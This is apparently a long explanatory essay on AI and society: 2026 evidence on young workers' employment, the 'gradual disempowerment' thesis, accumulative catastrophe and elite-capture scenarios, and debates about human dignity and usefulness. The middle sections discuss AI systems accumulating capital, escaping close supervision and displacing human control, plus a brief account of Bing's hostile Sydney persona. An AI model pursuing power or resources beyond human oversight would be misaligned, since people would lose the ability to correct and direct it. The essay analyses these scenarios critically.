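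### What the labour market showed in 2026

Because AI cannot yet do most jobs, today's employment figures can't settle whether wages will eventually collapse, but they can show whether AI has begun to displace workers, and which ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

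The best-known evidence of displacement concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

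Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The widely quoted 19% is the gap between these two sets of occupations. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would have ended with 89 and the less exposed set with 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Total employment at that age fell by only about 2%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

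This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more young workers, and base pay hardly changed. Most of those harmed never got a first job in the occupation, so layoff counts would not include them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models. The data separate requests that hand a task over to the AI from those in which a person works with it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people most often handed tasks over, but not in those where they most often worked with the AI. This is what we would expect from the task account, and it is the study's strongest sign that AI is partly the cause of the decline.

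The paper does not claim to have measured AI's causal effect, and two of its own checks weaken the result. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from about 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove a separate problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. The second check uses the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP sample.

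Other economists have proposed different causes. In a paper published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet called the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate barely changed.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that juniors who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes them less attractive to hire. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same ones that are exposed to AI. Rankings of jobs on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so if a study measures only exposure to AI, its estimate of AI's effect may include the effect of remote work.

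Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. On its own, high exposure to AI predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and so did high exposure to remote work. When they included both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found fewer junior hires where employers had actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022.

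The timing supports those who doubt that AI started the decline in junior hiring. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he said the decline seemed to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release.

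Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the remote-work test as closely as they could with their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams measure seniority differently and use different records, which may explain the disagreement. Remote work better explains why the decline started early, but it doesn't obviously explain why young people fare worst where users hand tasks over to AI. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their test only compares juniors with seniors. If AI reduced the hiring of both equally, the junior share would not change.

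AI was still rare in business when young workers' prospects began to worsen. According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used it. AI is therefore an unlikely cause of the earliest decline, but the 2023 figure is weak evidence about its effect in 2026, when far more people were using it at work.

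Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, suggest that 2026 might be the first year when workplace use of AI was widespread enough for its effects to show. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to examine unemployment in June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included those who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, but there was still no significant increase.

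This result can be consistent with the gap in the payroll data. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café still counts as employed, although she has lost the career she trained for. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that typically don't need a degree. Underemployment was common long before ChatGPT, so the 42% doesn't measure AI's effect, but it shows how much an unemployment rate can leave out.

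Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats this as a sign that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. That inference fails if AI also displaces workers without degrees. Dominski and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), find that the decline falls on young workers without a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise find a gap in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30.

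The newest evidence, from November 2026, is about managers' intentions. Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August and asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level work. They randomly assigned some managers to read about standardised tasks and others to read about tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. The position was entry-level in both cases, so the difference came from the tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's account would suggest.

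The same managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most of all at entry level. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to work alongside AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too. A firm's finances may affect these forecasts, because some managers at firms with falling revenue may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall further, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily growing.

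## Losing power without a sudden catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a population that employers and governments no longer need could lose control of its own future, and eventually die out, without any AI system seizing power. This scenario does not fit the usual division between sudden extinction and slow displacement, because it begins with lost jobs and can end in extinction. Payroll records can track lost jobs and wages, but not the wider effects of people no longer being needed.

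### Why institutions serve people

Most people in rich countries can buy coffee whenever they want it, though nobody arranges this for their benefit. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they want wages, and customers can afford it because they earn wages too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Most of the economy depends on people as both workers and customers, so it has to provide much of what they want.

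The paper finds a similar dependence in states and in culture. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a firm, but institutions also need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think people can easily underestimate how much this need protects them, because nobody has seen a society without it. Even a dictator needs the support of enough soldiers and police officers, and needs workers to tax. If AI could do these jobs instead, the protection would weaken.

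| | What people supply now | How this protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and most of the demand | Firms have to pay workers and please customers | Most people lose their wages, so their spending counts for less |
| Culture | The minds that create and pass on ideas | An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them | AI systems can spread ideas whether or not people thrive on them |
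| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Rulers need a productive population and staff who will obey | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines carry out orders |

People could lose power to AI without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one whose AI makes better decisions faster, and armies face the same pressure. Employers also have to pay human workers a minimum wage and make social contributions, while an AI system brings few such costs. Expectations can speed up the shift. If students and firms expect AI to take over accounting, they will invest less in training human accountants, who will then be even less able to compete.

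The cultural part of the argument is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from mind to mind, some because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Harmful ideas have always been limited by their need for people to spread them. A sect that persuades its members to starve, for example, soon dies out. If AI systems can pass ideas on, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people it ruined are gone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

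A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts became training data for later models. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 could slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because models could easily reproduce it.

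For states, the nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such states tend to answer less to their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also use machines for policing, and so not depend on human officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. But oil money may do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to undermine established democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

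### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that checks and balances would only shift the burden from companies to the state. If companies stopped paying people, the state could tax the companies and hand out the money. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on its payments, and the balance of power would move toward the state. The arrangement would protect citizens only if the state kept serving their interests when it no longer had to.

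Other remedies have similar weaknesses. A government that regulates what AI systems may say to protect people from manipulation also gains power over what citizens can learn about the government. If citizens get more direct control of the state, whoever shapes their opinions gains more control of it too. Companies can also buy influence over law and culture. Tobacco companies did so for decades, and an AI industry with a much larger share of the economy would have far more to spend.

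These examples show that remedies can backfire, but not how often they would. The argument holds only if most remedies fail, in most countries, over a long period.

### From lost influence to extinction

In the paper's terms, people are relatively disempowered if they stay well off but decide less and less of what happens, and absolutely disempowered if they struggle to meet even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if data centres outbid people for the land, energy and raw materials needed for food and housing. Suppliers would then lose interest in customers who can't pay, and nobody would maintain the infrastructure that keeps them alive. By then people would lack both the money to buy what they need and the political power to demand it.

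Kulveit and colleagues say that this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they do not estimate how likely it is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. If that happens, he thought the handover would most likely come in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. According to the newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long, even if engineers had learned to make AI do what its users want.

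This is the weakest step in the argument. Keeping eight billion people alive takes a lot of land and energy today, but it might take only a small share of what a vastly larger economy could produce. People would die out only if whoever controlled that economy refused to spare that share, everywhere and permanently. They might refuse, since people with plenty have often let others starve. But one government that permanently kept enough farmland off the market could prevent extinction, although most people might still be poor and powerless.

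### Collapse, or rule by a few

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but one that ends in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the usual scenarios decisive because one event, such as the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence, settles humanity's fate. She quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In what she calls an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

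Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept basic income too low to help much. Fake media have made it hard to believe anything, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack by AI then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. The earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

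One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which institutions may work better than ever, with less crime, faster growth and more efficient public services, while gradually ceasing to answer to people. Anyone watching only for the visible breakdown of institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario would miss this change.

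Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a third version, in which a few people control the machines and everyone else loses. He argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent strikes and revolts, and supported public education and healthcare because they needed capable workers. With advanced AI and robots, elites would no longer need those workers and would have less to fear from a revolt, so they would have no incentive to pay for a basic income either. Even feudal lords, he notes, depended on peasants to grow their food and on stewards and blacksmiths to keep their estates running.

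Carvalho gives the example of a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners, and the state taxes every stage. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, the state has no sales, wages or purchases left to tax. He presents this future as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

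He calls the problem "Humans vs Humans". In the scenario he describes, an elite ends up with more power than any before it. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might lose control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise them closely.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would give up their power with so little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. In both accounts, he says, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and people hardly ever fight back.

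History suggests that workers would resist being displaced by AI. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička also mentions the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023, and he notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost out to it. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of power less likely.

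Predictions can also change what they predict. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent a takeover, by provoking people to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of such AI strongly enough to redirect its development.

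Jedlička is right that both papers say little about organised revolt. But Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would also lose the power to resist. A strike doesn't hurt a firm that has no workers, and a government with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. They also warn that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on when it comes. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios still needed scripts. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out.

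People might also have trouble noticing what to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a tax form hasn't necessarily lost any power. She has lost some if the chatbot leaves her with a false picture of reality, or with value judgements that are not authentically her own. The study connects this to gradual disempowerment through the workplace. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' output drifts away from what people value. Each decision to use such a team could look sensible, and none would give protesters an obvious target.

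### Shares and votes

People can live well without being useful if they own things, as many retirees do. If humans owned all the AI companies, the profits would go to humans. This would not help the many people who own almost nothing, but it might seem to protect humanity as a whole.

To see how that protection could fade, suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI systems have found a legal way to own the other 10%. People spend part of their returns on living, so their wealth grows by 3% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so theirs grows by 10%. After 50 years people own about 25% of all capital, and after 100 years just over 1%, although nobody has taken anything from them. By then they are also about 19 times as rich as at the start. Whether they can still afford a house depends on how much the AI systems will pay for the land.

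This particular decline doesn't happen if AI systems can't own property. But shareholders who no longer understand what their companies do have to rely on AI managers, and these shareholders keep their shares only as long as a state enforces their ownership.

People can vote whether or not they are wealthy or useful. Politicians court pensioners, who do no paid work, but pensioners live in economies that still need workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections could continue while deciding less and less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Carvalho adds that once income tax stopped bringing in much money, governments would have to negotiate with the AI industry for revenue, and the industry would gain a say in what governments funded.

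Shares and votes would probably slow people's loss of power, and they are much easier to defend than to win back. But they only protect people if the powerful honour them, and the worry is that the powerful would no longer have a reason to.

### The comfortable decline of the aristocracy

Some people question whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution. Few people now regret this. Aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, since the whole economy was growing, and most other people gained. Barnett argued that AI systems might likewise pursue their own goals and trade peacefully with humans, and that their interests may deserve consideration too. Nine months earlier, in a comment on *The argument for near-term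 human disempowerment through AI*, he had complained that "disempowerment" is vague, since it could describe people who receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living.

Supporters of the disempowerment argument draw a different lesson from the same history. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned all the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings started with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's similar argument that owning capital does not keep a group in power when the economy is growing and changing fast.

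The two lessons are compatible, because aristocrats could lose their power and still live comfortably. Barnett's comparison shows that having a smaller share of power is not always harmful, but it is less reassuring about AI than it first seems.

English aristocrats were luckier than the many French nobles who were executed in the 1790s and the many Russian ones who lost everything after 1917. The aristocrats who did well had the same bodily needs as the people who overtook them, so an economy that produced more food and better houses for the middle class produced them for dukes too. An economy run by and for machines need not produce either. A duke's grandchildren could also join the new order as bankers or ordinary voters, but humans can't become AI systems.

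People approve of the aristocracy's decline mainly because power passed to a majority who had never had any say. Transferring power from people to AI would be a similar improvement only if AI systems can be wronged by having no say. If they can, Barnett has a stronger case, though it would support sharing power with them more than surrendering it.

### Survival, income and self-government

Duvenaud's example of figurehead kings also helps to separate the fear of losing power from fears about death, poverty and status. A constitutional monarch is safe, rich and honoured, but has almost no influence over how the country is run. Suppose AI put everyone in this position for life. Nobody would die early or be poor, and the machines would treat everyone with great ceremony. Someone who would still refuse this arrangement cares about self-government, which is people's power to decide together how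 they will live and to change their minds later.

The fear for survival assumes that losing influence would lead to starvation, which is the least certain part of the argument. Secure supplies of food, land and energy would remove most of this fear. The fear about income is about wages and what they can buy, and a payment that nobody could withdraw would largely address it. The worry about self-government would remain, and it matters to the other two because people who can't influence those in power can't make them keep a promise of food or money.

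None of the three fears fully covers this loss of power. The fear of extinction covers a permanent, worldwide loss, since humanity would then have lost its prospects, but not a country that loses control of its affairs for fifty years and then regains it. The fear of displacement covers the bargaining power people get from their work, but not their power as voters or jurors. The fear of losing status doesn't fully cover it either, because status and power don't always go together. A monarch can keep a high status without governing, and a nation could feel humbled by its machines and still govern itself.

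People may value self-government for different reasons. Some might be content with an AI government that always did what its citizens would have voted for and could never change. These people value self-government mainly as protection. Others would object because they want people to make the decisions themselves, including the bad ones.

People who live under dictators have little self-government to lose, but AI could take away their best chance of gaining it. General strikes and mutinies work against rulers who need workers and soldiers, and AI could replace both.

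## The fear of losing human standing

People could lose standing even if they kept their power. The opposite happened to constitutional monarchs, who lost power but kept their standing. "Standing" can mean several things, and AI does not threaten them all in the same way.

| Kind of status | What it consists of | How AI could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Humanity's place as the most intelligent species | By being more intelligent |
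| Personal standing | A person's position among other people | By letting anyone do what only a few could do before |
| Being needed | Other people's reliance on what a person does | By doing the same thing well enough and more cheaply |
| Dignity | The moral worth owed to everyone, however able or useful | Perhaps not at all, though people might respect it less |

A program now does in a second what the translator spent twenty years learning to do. If it lets beginners translate as well as she can, she loses her place above them, although clients may still need somebody to run it. If it replaces all translators, she may still be the best in the country, but clients no longer need her. Either way, people owe her as much respect as a person and as much protection from harm as before. The program also doesn't have to be more intelligent than she is overall, so humanity's rank may be unaffected.

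Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr suggest that AI might end humanity's exclusive claim to moral standing, and they mention Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. Rank and personal standing are comparative, so one party can rise only if another falls, but humans would not have less dignity if machines had it too. When countries abolished slavery, people who had always been free lost their rank above others but kept all of their moral worth.

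### Freud's three blows

The best-known account of how humanity lost rank comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, Freud (1920) tried to explain why his theories put people off. He blamed narcissism, meaning humanity's love of itself, and said science had badly wounded it three times. The 1920 text is an English translation of an essay first published in Hungarian on 1 January 1917, according to the German publisher Psychosozial-Verlag.

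The first blow, the cosmological one, came when Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the universe. People had believed that the earth stood still there, and took this as a sign that they were lords of the universe. The second, biological blow came when Darwin showed that humans descended from animals. People had denied that animals could reason and had claimed a divine origin for themselves. The third blow was psychological. People still thought that they ruled their own minds, but psychoanalysis taught that much of mental life is unconscious, so that the ego is "not master in its own house". Freud called this the most painful blow. It came from his own theory, and the list let him attribute resistance to that theory to hurt pride.

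Freud acknowledged that Aristarchus of Samos had said in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun, but he thought the blow fell only when people generally accepted the idea. A blow in Freud's sense is therefore a change in what people believe about themselves.

### AI as the fourth

Several writers have added machines to Freud's list of blows to human pride. The historian Bruce Mazlish did so in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argued that people differ from machines only in degree and would soon stop thinking of themselves as separate from them. Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but unconvincing. Mazlish's blow resembles Darwin's because it makes machines our relatives without requiring them to outdo us.

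More recent versions do involve being outdone. In *Freud would have called AI a ‘narcissistic insult’ to humanity*, Jackelén (2025), a theologian and former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, calls the fourth insult "intellectual". Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, call it "cognitive decentering", the displacement of humans from the perceived apex of intelligence. They say this depends on what AI can do, not on whether it is conscious. They also expect it to be more disruptive than the blows from Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, whose work took long study to sink in. People encounter AI every day when they translate a letter or ask for advice, and intelligence is closely tied to their sense of who they are and who should have authority.

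Building AI can also make people prouder of humanity. The New Atlantis' *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience* describes modern humans as claiming a godlike power to create artificial intelligence while also feeling contempt for their own species. Unlike the sun, which Copernicus put at the center of the universe in Earth's place, AI is made by humans, and a species that builds something cleverer than itself could reasonably boast about it. Most people had no part in building AI, though, and may find it hard to take pride in what a few companies achieved.

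### How far the comparison holds

Freud's first example is doubtful as history. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, shows that many learned writers before Copernicus considered the centre of the universe its lowest place. They thought coarse, heavy matter sank there, and Dante put Satan at the midpoint of the earth. The medieval philosopher Maimonides wrote that things grow darker and more inert the nearer they are to the centre. On this view, Copernicus raised the earth's status by placing it among the stars. Danielson's evidence comes from scholars and poets, so it can't show how ordinary people felt, but it suggests that the supposed demotion was a later invention.

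People could also see Darwin's theory as raising their standing, depending on what they had been proud of before. A historian quoted in Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* says Freud took the pairing of Copernicus and Darwin from the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond. In his eulogy for Darwin, du Bois-Reymond said that humans had previously stood apart from other living things and had now taken their "proper place at the head" of them.

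People have not always been proud of being the most intelligent creatures. A reader of *the fourth humiliation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that medieval Christians believed in nine orders of angels, all cleverer than humans. The reader adds that superior minds are easier to accept if you never meet them than if they are on your computer.

AI also differs from the earlier blows because it could take away a superiority that humans actually had. The LessWrong post describes a humiliation as the loss of an illusion to which people's self-love is attached. Copernicus deprived people only of a false belief, since the earth had never been at the centre. But humans really have been better than anything else on Earth at mathematics and translation. If AI surpasses them, it won't help to tell them that they should never have believed in their superiority, because the belief was true.

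The earlier discoveries didn't compete with anyone, either. A clerk in 1870 could read Darwin on Sunday and go back to the same job on Monday. Cambria and colleagues call the earlier wounds "primarily epistemic", meaning that they changed what people believed, and say that AI has practical consequences as well. Jackelén observes that humanity has coped quite well with Freud's three insults. But people coped by changing how they saw themselves, which won't bring back a translator's clients. Freud's list is therefore a better guide to losing rank than to no longer being needed.

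### Does human worth depend on being the cleverest?

The fear that AI will diminish human beings often relies on a short argument:

1. Human worth rests on superior intelligence.
2. AI will surpass human intelligence.
3. So human worth will fall.

Many people respond by disputing the second premise. In her essay, which Worldcrunch republished, Jackelén describes three such attempts. One is to rename the technology "co-intelligence", to make it sound like a supplement to our own minds. Another is to call language models "stochastic parrots", which combine patterns of words without grasping what they mean. The third is to say that humans have many intelligences, including moral and artistic ones, and that AI lacks most of them. She doubts that any of these is enough. Suppose someone is terrified of dying and their partner is too upset to help, while an AI assistant gives advice that feels caring.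 That person will hardly mind what the assistant is called or whether it truly understands.

Replies of this kind may also need constant revision. According to the LessWrong post, people keep drawing lines that machines supposedly can't cross, then draw new ones when a machine crosses them. The researcher who wrote it admits to doing the same by saying that Claude writes the code "but the thinking is still mine". The Vatican took a more principled position in *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. According to P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Vatican insists there that intelligence in the fullest sense involves conscience, responsibility and spiritual openness to truth. That may well be the right way to use the word, but an AI that lacked all of these could still outperform people at almost everything they get credit for.

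The first premise is easier to reject, because "worth" is ambiguous. If it means rank, the argument is sound enough, but its conclusion is only that humans will no longer be the most intelligent. If it means dignity, the premise is very hard to believe. A newborn can't reason, and a man with advanced dementia may have largely lost the ability, but few people think killing them is less wrong than killing anyone else. If dignity increased with intelligence, a clever woman would have more of it than her slower brother.

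Basing dignity on *superior* intelligence is even odder. Humans will be as intelligent on the day AI overtakes them as they were the day before. If dignity depended on being more intelligent than others, humans might already have lost it, since more intelligent beings could be living in a distant galaxy without our knowing.

Immanuel Kant's account avoids this problem because it ties dignity to the capacity to reason and act on moral principles, which a person can have whether or not anyone else has more of it. Kant contrasted dignity with price, since only something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. AI could push the price of a translator's work down to almost nothing without affecting her dignity. But Kant's account is hard to apply to a newborn baby, who can't yet act on principles, and this is one reason to look for a different basis for dignity.

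Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, bases human dignity on humanity's relation to God. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas EN* (2026) explains that this dignity comes before any judgement of a person's function or productivity. A passage quoted in *Magnifica Humanitas. Safeguarding the Human in the Digital Age* says that it belongs to every human being "simply by virtue of existing". On this view, babies and people with dementia have it, and no machine could take it away. Philosophers such as Peter Singer object that species is as arbitrary a basis for moral worth as race. The Church can answer that God created and loves every human being, but this won't persuade someone who doesn't believe it.

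The pope also said that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence*). This may seem inconsistent, because if dignity doesn't depend on ability, being surpassed can't reduce it. But he may have been thinking of transhumanism, the project of using technology to outgrow human limits. The Boston Pilot's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* lists it among the encyclical's subjects. According to *Leo's First Encyclical* (Where Peter Is), he also warns people against seeing themselves as projects to be optimised. On this reading, people will always have their dignity, and the danger is that they will forget it and treat themselves and others as if they had none.

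**Sentience.** Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have given moral weight to any being that can feel. On this view, the arrival of AI doesn't reduce human worth, because a toothache is equally bad for a human whether or not something cleverer exists. But AI systems would have moral weight too if they can feel. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed digital minds that could be much more numerous than humans, or have much more intense experiences. Human interests would count for as much as before, but they might be outweighed whenever they conflicted with those of the machines, for example over electricity.

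**Relationships.** Jackelén's answer to the fourth insult emphasises relationships, along with transcendence, fallibility and responsibility. A mother doesn't love her son for his exam results, and she wouldn't swap him for a cleverer boy. Relationships explain why people can't simply be replaced, but they seem to leave out a hermit whom nobody knows or misses. Catholic teaching includes the hermit because it holds that God created everyone for communion. A secular version would have to say that he matters because he could have relationships, which would make his worth depend on an ability again.

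Cambria and colleagues also deny that dignity must rest on being the most intelligent, but they suggest that human identity might shift towards wisdom, empathy and ethical reasoning. These are abilities too, and the paper's own thought experiment involves AI that outperforms people at everything, including ethical deliberation. Anyone who came to base their self-respect on empathy instead of calculation would face the same problem later.

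Some people can't easily reject the first premise. Freud wrote that humans had denied animals the power of reason in order to set themselves apart from them. Anyone who thinks farming pigs is fine because pigs are less intelligent than we are has accepted that greater intelligence brings greater moral claims. They need another justification for farming pigs, or they have to admit that the same reasoning could apply to them if a machine were much more intelligent than they are.

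### Vanity and the wish to be useful

Being needed is harder to defend than dignity, and no longer being needed can hurt even people who are sure of their moral worth. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century, but dreaded the adjustment ordinary people would have to make. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, contrasts the old promise of relief from work with "the spectre of human uselessness".

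The fear of losing human standing is sometimes vanity, but not always. Suppose a researcher has spent ten years looking for a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, and an AI system finds it two years before she would have. If she wishes the system had failed, she is putting her own importance above 200,000 lives. But she might be delighted about the cure and still be sad that she has nothing left to do for the patients. That sadness isn't vain, because helping people is a reasonable thing to want from a life, and she can regret losing the chance without wishing anyone to stay ill.

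The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should welcome the end of paid work, because he believes it makes many of them unhappy. But in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, he worries that automation could leave people with less to achieve. To achieve something, a person has to bring it about through their own effort and skill. If AI finds the cures and proves the theorems, people will enjoy the results but won't have produced them.

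Danaher's preferred solution is for people to seek achievement in games and other pursuits they set for themselves. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but they choose to hit it with clubs. A machine that gets the ball there faster doesn't spoil golf, because golfers aren't trying to be efficient.

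In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would be left if machines made even more of our efforts unnecessary. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to do paid work, from deep redundancy, in which most other effort has lost its practical purpose too. Under shallow redundancy, a retired accountant could still keep fit, learn French and bring up her grandchildren. If redundancy were deep, a pill would keep her fit, a device would give her fluent French without study, and a robot would bring up the children better than she could.

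Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. It could contain pleasure, rich experiences, activities that people do for their own sake, and purposes that only a particular person can fulfil. If a man has promised to knit his sister a scarf, a robot could make a nicer one but couldn't keep his promise for him. Similarly, if a girl wants her father at the school play, robots couldn't take his place, even if they were more attentive.

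These two answers address different losses. Games offer achievement, but they do little for someone who wants to be needed, because nobody else's life goes worse if a golfer misses a putt. Personal ties do better, though a need that others invent out of kindness may not count. If the sister asked for the scarf only to keep her brother occupied, and he found out, he would probably feel humoured. Personal ties also involve fewer people than some jobs do. A surgeon may have mattered to thousands of strangers. People may also need each other less once machines provide company, as Jackelén's example of the frightened patient suggests.

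### Go, chess and mathematics

Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 international Go titles when he played Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. Cambria and colleagues write that people once thought Go required uniquely human intuition. Lee expected to win at least four of the five games, but he lost four. After the defeat that decided the match, he said that Lee Sedol had lost, not humanity. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat.

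Lee's standing among people hardly suffered. He is still the only person to have beaten AlphaGo in a formal match game, and that win made him more famous. He was also needed as much as before, since his fans still wanted to watch him. But first place lost its meaning for him. He had thought that being the best human player meant being the best player of any kind, so for him, personal standing depended on humanity's rank. This kind of loss falls mainly on people at the very top, because a player ranked five-hundredth in the world already knew that others were better.

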